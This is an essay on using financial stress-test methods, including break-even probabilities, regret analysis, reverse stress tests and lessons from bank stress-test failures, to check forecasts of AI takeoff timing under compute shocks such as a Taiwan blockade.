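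The review concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario's main output is a single quantity, and weakest when it is a complex story. This seems right for takeoff too, since a milestone date is a single quantity and "at least two years late" has a clear boundary. A forecaster can give a probability for the delay without giving one for each story about war or a slump. The review also finds that explicit likelihoods are more valuable when a scenario has many different users. A company that commissions its own stress test can question the analyst, but readers of a public forecast can't.

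There may also be no probability worth giving. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, warn that experts' probabilities may describe the world poorly, and that decision-makers tend to believe the ones that suit their values and priorities. The estimates for Taiwan differ enough to allow this. A company that doesn't want to pay for spare capacity can cite RAND's rate of 2 per cent a year, while a ministry that wants to subsidise it can cite the 12 per cent implied by Metaculus' question on a blockade.

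Rebonato, in *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them*, thinks this pessimism goes too far. Investors can't value a company without some idea of how likely its future profits are. He estimates how strict climate policy will be in two ways. One starts from a few facts, such as the price of European emission permits, and picks the distribution that assumes the least beyond them. The other starts from the carbon taxes that economists recommend and lowers them, because politicians have mostly ignored the advice. Expected warming by 2100 is 2.80 °C with the first method and 2.75 °C with the second. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both methods use the same permit price to bring the distribution down to what governments actually do.

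A forecaster could use the first method to estimate how often a conflict would stop compute growth for at least two years. If the only known fact is the average length of a stop, the distribution that adds the least information is an exponential one, and

chance that a stop lasts at least 24 months = exp(−24 / average length in months)

The chance is 30 per cent if the average is 20 months and 14 per cent if it is 12 months. But Rebonato had a market price to start from. No market trades the length of blockades, so the forecaster would be replacing one guess with another, though perhaps an easier one.

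### What detailed stories do to belief

Energy policy specialists Granger Morgan and David Keith criticized the climate scenarios again in 2008, this time for being stories. They argued that adding detail to a story makes it seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to imagine other routes to the same outcome. A few detailed scenarios can therefore make people more confident about the future, even though the scenarios were meant to make them less confident.

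Suppose a blockade, an earthquake, sabotage, an export ban and a failure of Taiwan's power supply each have an independent 1 per cent chance of stopping chip supply for two years. The chance of a two-year stop is then about 5 per cent. A forecaster publishes a vivid account of the blockade, and a reader concludes that a blockade has a 3 per cent chance of stopping supply and that nothing else could. The reader now overestimates the risk from a blockade by a factor of three but underestimates the total risk of a stop, putting it at 3 per cent instead of about 5.

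This is a good argument against vivid stress scenarios, but it applies less to a reverse stress test, in which the analyst starts with the loss of compute growth and then writes the story. If the analyst gives each loss at least two quite different causes, readers are less likely to confuse the loss with one story about it. Adding a probability to the blockade story alone would not have corrected the reader's second mistake.

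### Break-even probabilities

The break-even probability is how likely a shock has to be before a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a government can pay for spare packaging plants. They cost 1 unit whether or not Taiwan's plants stop, and save 20 units if they do. The plants pay for themselves on average if

probability of the shock > cost ÷ saving = 1 ÷ 20 = 5 per cent

The government then only has to judge whether the chance of the shock is above or below the break-even of 5 per cent. For Taiwan, the 75 years without a war are not enough to decide this. They gave an interval for the annual rate that works out at a chance of 0.0015 to 7.5 per cent over the 28 months, and the break-even lies inside it.

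A government that cares only about average costs could use the mean estimate. The mean is 1.5 per cent with the Jeffreys prior and 3 per cent if all rates are equally likely beforehand, and neither is high enough to justify building the plants. RAND's rate gives 4.6 per cent, which is just too low, while Metaculus' November rate for an invasion gives 11 per cent, which is more than enough.

If the plants saved only 5 units, the break-even would be 20 per cent. The whole interval lies below that, so the historical record would be enough to reject the plants, and further research on the rate would not change the decision. The blockade forecast of 24 per cent would still favour the plants, but only if the great majority of blockades stopped compute growth for two years.

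A record without wars can show that an expensive precaution isn't worth buying. It can hardly ever show that a cheap precaution is worth buying, because the interval for the probability of war starts almost at zero.

The saving is uncertain too. If AI companies could make most of their progress with the chips they already have, spare plants might well save 5 units instead of 20.

Several other things move the break-even:

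- If the plants would work only half the time, they save 10 units on average and the break-even doubles to 10 per cent.
- If they would also help after an earthquake, the combined probability of the war and the earthquake has to exceed 5 per cent.
- If the shock would bankrupt the buyer, a loss of 20 hurts more than twenty losses of 1, and the break-even is lower.

Timing matters most in the running example. If the plants take two years to build, they are ready for only the last four of the 28 months. Even at the top of the interval, the chance that a war begins in those four months is about 1 per cent. Half-built plants would still shorten a stop that began earlier, but the full saving of 20 is too optimistic for a government that starts building now.

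### Comparing plans by regret

An analyst can use a break-even probability to compare one precaution with doing nothing. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a broader method, robust decision making, for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. The analyst compares several plans across many possible futures and looks for one that does reasonably well in most of them. A common measure is regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

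The table extends the packaging example, again with illustrative numbers. In a funding slump, the spare plants have no customers, and the government has to pay another 2 units to keep them open.

| Scenario | Cost of relying on Taiwan | Cost of building spare plants | Regret of relying on Taiwan | Regret of building spare plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Funding slump | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
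| Two-year loss of Taiwan's plants | 30 | 11 | 19 | 0 |

The government's maximum regret is 3 units if it builds the plants and 19 if it doesn't, so a cautious government might build them on that basis alone. This comparison would favor building even if the chance of losing Taiwan were one in a billion, so the analyst also has to ask which probabilities would reverse the choice.

Let p be the probability of losing Taiwan's plants and q the probability of a slump. Building is better on average if

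19p > 1 · (1 − p − q) + 3q

which simplifies to

p > 5% + q / 10

If a slump is impossible, the break-even probability of losing Taiwan is 5 per cent, as before. If a slump has a 20 per cent chance, the break-even rises to 7 per cent, which is close to the top of the interval from the historical record. A government that worries about an AI bubble therefore has a weaker case for spare plants. It can use this result without exact values for p and q, as long as it can judge which side of the break-even line they fall on.

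Lempert and colleagues show a diagram of this kind for climate policy. The axes are the chance of severe climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate, and a shaded area marks the combinations for which one strategy remains the best. In the underlying study, the choice of strategy hardly depended on the other uncertainties considered.

A real analysis would use thousands of takeoff runs instead of three rows. An analyst looking for the most likely date would weight the runs and publish a distribution. An analyst using robust decision making would apply scenario discovery to the same runs to find the cases where a plan does badly, then look for a cheap change that would help in those cases.

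In the example, the government could buy land, get permits and order the machines that take longest to deliver now, then build only if war looks more likely. Suppose this costs 0.3 units and saves 12 if Taiwan's plants stop, which is less than the full plan saves because the new plants would be finished later. Leaving slumps aside, this third plan beats doing nothing if the chance of losing Taiwan is above 2.5 per cent, and beats building everything now if the chance is below about 9 per cent. A government would choose it at any estimate from 3 to 8 per cent, so much of the disagreement about the rate no longer affects the decision.

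Lempert and colleagues concede that the method is in many respects more subjective than the usual approach, because analysts choose the models, the ranges and the plans. Nobody would have found the half-measure if it hadn't been on the list of plans. They also accept that ordinary probabilities are probably more useful when scientists understand a problem well, or when there are few opportunities to hedge. For example, a small AI company that can only sign or refuse one contract for chips would gain little from thousands of model runs.

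### Publishing the result

Most forecasters don't know what their readers will decide, so they can't calculate a break-even for them. They can publish the no-shock forecast with a short list of shocks that would break it, and signs that each one is becoming more likely. For the running example, with the same illustrative inputs, the list could look like this:

| Shock, starting now | Milestone (months from now) | Possible warning signs |
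|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | |
| Compute stops growing for two years, after a war or an earthquake | 52 | Insurers stop covering ships to Taiwan; chip companies build up unusual stocks |
| Compute growth halves for four years, in a funding slump or because of power shortages | 52 | Cloud companies cut their spending plans; builders cancel data centres |
| Governments stop all growth in compute for two years | 52 | The United States and China start work on checking each other's data centres |
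| A new algorithm makes the time horizon eight times longer | 16 | Small AI models suddenly match much larger ones |

An earthquake gives no useful warning, and a forecaster should tell readers so. For the other shocks, it helps to write down in advance which signs would change the forecast, and how. Berkowitz allows the probability of a crisis to rise after large market movements, but notes that outsiders find it hard to review a model if the risk manager can change the probability at will. If a forecaster announces in January that a 30 per cent cut in cloud spending would double the slump rate, readers can check whether the forecaster doubles it when such a cut happens.

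The list of scenarios should be short. Nearly all later studies used only one or two of the six emission scenarios that the IPCC published in 1992. If the scenarios differ only in size, an even number is safer than an odd one. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that people given a low, a middle and a high value tend to take the middle one as a confident prediction. If a forecaster published delays of zero, one and two years, headlines would probably present the one-year delay as the forecast.

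Forecasters should also label an extreme shock as extreme. In 2002 a Pentagon office asked consultants for a worst-case scenario of sudden climate change. They imagined that Europe would cool by 6 °F by 2020 and that shortages would create 400 million migrants, and they admitted that this stretched plausibility. In 2004 a British newspaper claimed to have obtained the report secretly and used it to attack American climate policy. The officials who had commissioned the scenario understood its purpose, but the public had no reason to. The review suggests publishing such extremes together with several mid-range scenarios. The same advice applies to AI takeoff forecasts, since a newspaper could just as easily run the headline "War over Taiwan delays AI by two years."

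Forecasters shouldn't assume the outcome of the decision that their forecast is meant to inform. If they assume that the government will build spare packaging plants, a blockade will look mild, and the government may conclude that it doesn't need the plants. GO-Science avoids this by leaving all British policy out of its scenarios.

### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), the AI Futures Project proposed what is probably the closest thing AI policy now has to a stress test. Anyone with a policy proposal would write a plausible, concrete story in which the policy makes the world better. If they can't, the proposal has a serious problem. At each step of the story, they would ask what happens next and whether each government and company is acting in its own interest.

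The group found a gap in its own plans this way. It was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would need technology for checking that the other side had stopped, and much of that technology didn't exist. The group added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed the group's policy priorities. In another example, two companies are racing and the leader isn't sure whether its AI is safe. A law that makes AI companies liable for damage wouldn't help there, although the group accepts that it might help in other scenarios.

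Like a stress test, the exercise follows one specified course of events and includes the responses of companies and governments. It also works without probabilities, which would be awkward in a story. The group acknowledges that readers can't tell which details the author is confident about, and that people who have written a story in great detail tend to overestimate how likely it is, much as Morgan and Keith warned.

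The main difference is that the same person writes the policy and the scenario. The Fed doesn't let banks write the scenario for the official result, and the ECB lets them but fixes the loss. Scenario scrutiny sets no minimum severity, so an author can choose a world in which the policy works. For smaller policies, the group suggests checking how far the author had to change the expected future before the policy made a difference. Scenario scrutiny also has no failure threshold and produces no number, so two people can read the same scenario and disagree about whether the policy passed.

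These gaps wouldn't be hard to fill. Someone other than the author could choose the shock, such as a blockade that begins six months into the US–Chinese pause, and define failure in advance, for instance as either country restarting its research within a year. The author would then have to continue the story from the start of the shock. A takeoff model could supply the numbers, such as how much compute each side had accumulated when the blockade began. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that has published five AI scenarios, recommends pairing stories with specific projections in this way.

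## How stress tests mislead and how to check one

Even a test with an outside scenario, a fixed threshold and a numerical result can reassure people just before a disaster. Several bank stress tests did this, mostly for ordinary reasons that a careful reader could have spotted at the time. A stress test of a takeoff forecast can fail for the same reasons.

### A model that nobody updated

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American home loans, and by mid 2008 they stood behind about $5.2 trillion of them. In 1992 Congress told their new regulator, OFHEO, to base part of their required capital on a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy loan losses and extreme interest rates. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test. When it came into force in 2002, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a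 company that met the standard was "effectively zero".

Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters that the test was in use. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took them over, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate loans. OFHEO had estimated its model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90 per cent of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Actual defaults in the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted, even with the true path of house prices as its input. Re-estimating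 the model every quarter would have cut the error by about half.

The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11 per cent in the test and by 18 per cent in reality. Frame and his colleagues don't blame OFHEO for this, since hardly anyone expected such a fall and a test can be sound without covering the worst possible case. They do criticise the scenario for having house prices rise slightly over the first two and a half years, because new loans are most likely to default in their first few years. With the actual path of house prices, an up-to-date model and a few extra variables, the test would have shown a shortfall two years before the takeover.

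Finally, the test covered only loans the companies already held. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Congress's auditors had advised against adding future loans because any assumptions about them would be speculative, but leaving them out meant assuming there would be none, which was also speculative.

A takeoff baseline goes out of date much faster than a mortgage model. The running example starts from a time horizon of 16 hours. Suppose this figure is six months old when the forecaster publishes the test. If the trend has held, the horizon has since gone through one and a half more doublings, and the milestone is 22 months away instead of 28. Halving compute growth for four years would then delay the milestone by 22 months, so the funding slump that broke the forecast no longer breaks it. A published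 test needs a date beside every input and a comparison between the baseline and what has happened since, so that readers can detect this fault.

The relationships in the model can also become outdated. The evidence that the horizon grows in proportion to compute comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families released in 2024. If AI companies now get more of their progress from methods not used in those families, that relationship may no longer hold, even with a recent starting horizon.

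OFHEO's rule about new loans also has a counterpart in AI forecasting. A forecaster who tests a funding collapse that starts in 2028 should apply it to the AI industry of 2028, which may have much larger debts than today's. A reader can check whether the starting date changes anything in the test besides the time left until the milestone.

### Models fitted to calm years

On 19 August 2008 the International Monetary Fund wrote of Iceland's banks that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". The country's three largest banks collapsed within two months. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) use this example in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*. They know of no test of a whole banking system before the crisis that detected the growing danger, and they think the tests made matters worse by giving false comfort.

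Part of the explanation is that in most models, a shock twice as large did roughly twice as much damage. In a real crisis, banks respond to losses by selling assets and lending less, which causes further losses. Few models included this feedback, and in those that did, it was weak. As a result, only an enormous shock could cause much damage in a model, and anyone who proposed one looked unreasonable. For example, one common measure of strain in lending between banks had mostly stayed between 10 and 15 basis points before the crisis, but later rose above 300.

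Borio and his colleagues also show that a model can understate losses when its data come from a calmer market. Like many banks before 2007, they treated securities backed by bundles of loans as if they were corporate bonds with the same credit rating. They assumed the worst default rates ever recorded for such bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a price fall three times as large as that of the worst year since 1990. Actual prices still fell further for every rating except the highest.

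Stress tests also typically put events in the wrong order. They start with a deep recession, whereas in a sample of 43 banking crises in 30 countries, the crisis generally began before output fell sharply. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) found that most scenarios based on past data were not severe enough unless the economy was already weak. Banks are often most fragile at the top of a boom, when high profits and few bad loans make them look healthiest.

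Takeoff models also rely on estimates of how compute affects the time horizon, and the data for those estimates come from years when compute grew quickly throughout, with no example of that growth stopping. A forecaster can't fix this, but should mention it in the published test and give results for more than one assumption about how much progress depends on new compute.

The missing feedback is easier to add. In the running example, a year without new compute delays the milestone by 12 months and affects nothing else. But a delay might disappoint investors, who would then pay for fewer chips, which would cause more delay. If each month of delay causes k further months, then

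total delay = first delay ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, an illustrative figure, the delay doubles to 24 months and the one-year shock breaks the forecast. A reader can look for this fault by listing the model's inputs and checking which change during the shock. If only the chips change, the test has probably left something out.

Borio and his colleagues suggest another check, which is to increase the shock until the system breaks. If that takes an absurdly large shock, the model is probably at fault. The simplest extrapolation from coding uplift fails this check because it has no term for compute, so even the largest compute shock would leave its forecast unchanged.

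### Scenarios that politics ruled out

In July 2010 European supervisors published a stress test of 91 banks. Seven failed, none of them Irish, according to Deutsche Welle (2010). By December Ireland was struggling to pay for its bank rescue, and in March 2011 its four main banks needed another €24 billion, as the financial commentator Doré notes.

The main worry that summer was that a government such as Greece's might not repay its debts. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) explains that the test mostly left out this risk. The scenario included no government default, and banks had to write down only the government bonds they held for trading, not the much larger amount they intended to keep. The pass mark, a capital ratio of 6 per cent, was easy to reach because national supervisors defined capital differently.

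The 2011 test was stricter because it used a narrower definition of capital and made banks set money aside for possible losses on bonds they intended to keep. Eight of 90 banks failed. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that had lent mainly to local authorities, passed easily in July and needed a government rescue in October. The European Commission defended the test by saying that government debt markets had deteriorated since then, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a weak defence, since a stress test is supposed to show how a bank would cope if conditions got worse.

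The European Banking Authority, which coordinated the test, later said that it could not have marked down Dexia's government bonds without contradicting the public position of the EU's leaders, as FIRSTonline reports. Doré argues that a catastrophic result was never possible, because publishing it would have started a panic. If so, a pass gave investors very little information. The authority did publish each bank's holdings of government debt, so outsiders could calculate the losses that the official scenario left out.

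A takeoff test can have the same problem if its sponsor dislikes some of the possible results. An AI company trying to raise money may not want to publish a scenario in which investors stop paying, and a government may not want to publish one in which it loses a war. Readers should therefore check who chose the shocks and whether they include the most obvious threat to the sponsor.

The failure threshold can also make a test too easy to pass. The running example uses a threshold of two years. There were reasons for that choice, but it was made after the forward test had produced delays of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.8 years, none of which reaches the threshold. With a threshold of one year, two of the three shocks would break the forecast. A published test should include the delays themselves and when the forecaster chose the threshold.

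It should also give the dates. An 18-month delay would only bring Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder back to about where it was before his April 2026 update. Someone who sees only "18 months late" could easily miss this.

### The bank that the Fed had not tested

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without having taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. It had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff memo, notes that American law requires only periodic tests for banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed's rules measure a bank's size by its average assets over four quarters. Silicon Valley Bank's average passed $100 billion only in 2021, and under the transition rules its first test would have come in 2024.

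An earlier test would probably not have helped. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Fed's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were deep recessions in which interest rates fell, which would have made the bonds more valuable. But the Fed raised rates from almost zero to more than 4.5 per cent within a year. After the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors withdrew about $42 billion in a day.

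In 2022, the bank's own model of interest-rate risk showed that the bank had breached its limits. According to the Fed's review of the failure, managers responded by changing an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. This lowered the calculated risk without changing the bonds the bank held.

The bank's failure suggests checking which AI developers a takeoff test leaves out and whether all its shocks push in the same direction. The EU's 2018 test also excluded some risky banks, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019). Many takeoff models follow only the leading company, so a test based on one of them can't show that a smaller developer with different suppliers would overtake that company.

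The Chinese company DeepSeek gave investors a shock of this kind in January 2025, when its cheap R1 model cut one company's market value by $593 billion in a day. Brown (2025), in *Technology Risk Lessons from the Rise of DeepSeek*, writes that as far as he knows, no stress test had included such an event. The risk managers he spoke to had thought seriously about AI but tended to assume that only a very large AI event could do much damage outside the industry.

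A breakthrough like this can move a takeoff forecast in either direction. In the running example, an algorithm that makes the time horizon eight times longer brings the milestone forward by a year, to 16 months from now. But if investors conclude that AI needs fewer chips and compute growth halves, those 16 months of progress take 32, and the milestone arrives four months later than first forecast. AI companies kept buying chips after DeepSeek's release, so this didn't happen then. But a stress test that includes only the faster progress leaves out a possible effect on funding.

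### Results that everyone can predict

The Fed's test has become easier to predict since 2009. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that, for banks that took part in both the 2013 and 2014 tests, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Different scenarios within the 2014 test also gave surprisingly similar patterns of losses. If a bank can predict nearly all of this year's results from last year's, running the test again adds little information.

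A predictable test can also change what banks do. OFHEO had to publish its model in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the results. Frame and his colleagues think this made the model cumbersome to change, turned the test into a compliance exercise, and allowed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to take risks that the model captured badly. In 2025 the Fed's staff proposed publishing the Fed's own models in full. They acknowledged that banks might all adopt the same model, and that public consultations might delay changes while risks build up where the test is lenient. They still favoured publication, partly because academics and analysts could then find mistakes.

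The case for publishing everything is stronger for takeoff stress tests, because no company's capital depends on the result, so nobody has much reason to game it. That would change if a government used the test to decide, say, how many spare chips an AI company must keep.

Uninformative results are already a problem. In the running example, a complete stop that ends before the milestone delays it by exactly the length of the stop. A forecaster who tests a two-year blockade every quarter will get a two-year delay every time. A useful published test should include at least one result that a reader could not have guessed from the shock alone, such as the finding that a ten-year squeeze causes less delay than a one-year stop.

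### What the tests did well

The 2009 American bank stress test is the best evidence that stress tests can work. According to Frame and his colleagues, observers widely saw the results as credible and thought they had reduced uncertainty about the banks. A study of bank share prices by Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino found that investors had already mostly guessed which banks needed capital, but learned something new from the size of each bank's shortfall.

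The test didn't do this alone. The Treasury had promised capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise it privately, so officials could report a bad result without causing the bank to fail. Europe had no comparable common fund in 2010. Even so, the European Court of Auditors (2014) concluded that European tests had helped start the recapitalisation of many banks, though the tests were of limited use without a check on the quality of the banks' loans.

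Borio and his colleagues think it makes sense that stress tests work better during a crisis than before one, because by then everyone can see where the trouble started and bankers take severe scenarios seriously. A takeoff test may likewise be more reliable a month after a blockade begins than today, because forecasters would know which factories had closed. It would be too late to build new factories, but governments and companies would still have to decide who gets the remaining chips.

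Tests can also be useful when their scenarios never happen. Brown compares them to a fire drill, which also prepares people to leave a building after a bomb threat or a chemical spill. He has found reverse stress tests especially helpful for technology risks. He describes an implausibly large disaster to a group of employees and asks them for the most plausible path to it. He asks junior staff first, since they often know things their managers don't. After several discussions, the same few bottlenecks tend to appear on many paths. For an AI company, advanced packaging might be a bottleneck whether the path begins with a war, an earthquake or an export ban. The company could then look for a second supplier without deciding which of the three is most likely.

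Giving companies the same test also exposes plans that can't all succeed. Borio and his colleagues mention banks that each reported a growing market share after the same shock. The ECB found a similar conflict in 2026, when many banks planned the same rescue measures. A forecaster can add up the computing capacity that AI companies plan to rent during a blockade and compare the total with what exists.

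### Rescues on time and stories taken literally

Assumed rescues are easy to overlook because they are often implied by the length of the shock. A forecaster who writes "compute growth stops for one year" has assumed that something restores growth after a year, perhaps new packaging plants in Arizona. The running example also assumes that growth returns to its full baseline rate on the first day of the second year. If growth recovers only to 75 per cent of baseline for the next two years, the delay rises from 12 months to 18. Readers can detect this fault if the forecaster names what ends each shock and includes a run in which the rescue comes late or not at all.

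A vivid story can mislead people even when the calculation behind it is sound. Morgan and Keith's objection to detailed scenarios applies here. Dropping the condition from "if compute stops growing for two years, AI arrives in 52 months" also turns a test result into a forecast. Careful writers keep the condition and the date in the same sentence, especially in the summary.

### Ten questions for a takeoff test

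The table applies these checks to the running example.

| Question | The running example |
|---|---|
| Does every input have a date, and has the forecaster compared the baseline with events since then? | Fails. The 16-hour horizon has no date. |
| If the data contain no interruption, does the test try several assumptions about the effect of one? | Passes. It varies the share of progress that depends on new compute. |
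| Does an absurdly large shock break the model? | Passes. If compute stops growing for good, AI never reaches the milestone. |
| Does the shock change the other inputs that it would affect in reality? | Fails. Hiring and investment carry on as before in the main results. |
| Does the test name what ends each shock, with a run in which the rescue comes late? | Fails. Growth returns to normal immediately. |
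| Did the forecaster set the failure threshold before seeing any results? | Fails. The forward results came first. |
| Do the shocks differ in cause and direction? | Passes. They include a war, a slump, a ban and a breakthrough. |
| Does the test cover every developer that could change the answer? | Fails. One path of compute stands for the whole industry. |
| Do the date and its condition appear together? | Passes. Each date in the published list has its shock beside it. |
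| Can an outsider repeat the test with different inputs? | Passes. It needs only a calculator. |

The running example passes five of the ten questions, but the total doesn't mean much, because one serious fault can make a test misleading. OFHEO's test would have easily passed the last question, since the regulator published every equation, but the test still missed most of the defaults. The third question is a good place to start, because if no shock can break the model, the answers to the other nine hardly matter.

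Fixing the faults one at a time also shows which ones change the result. In the forward test, losing Taiwan's chips for a year delayed the milestone by 12 months, well short of the two-year threshold. With the slow recovery described above, the delay is 18 months. If each month of delay also adds a quarter of a month because investors lose confidence, the total grows to 18 ÷ 0.75 = 24 months, which reaches the threshold and breaks the forecast.
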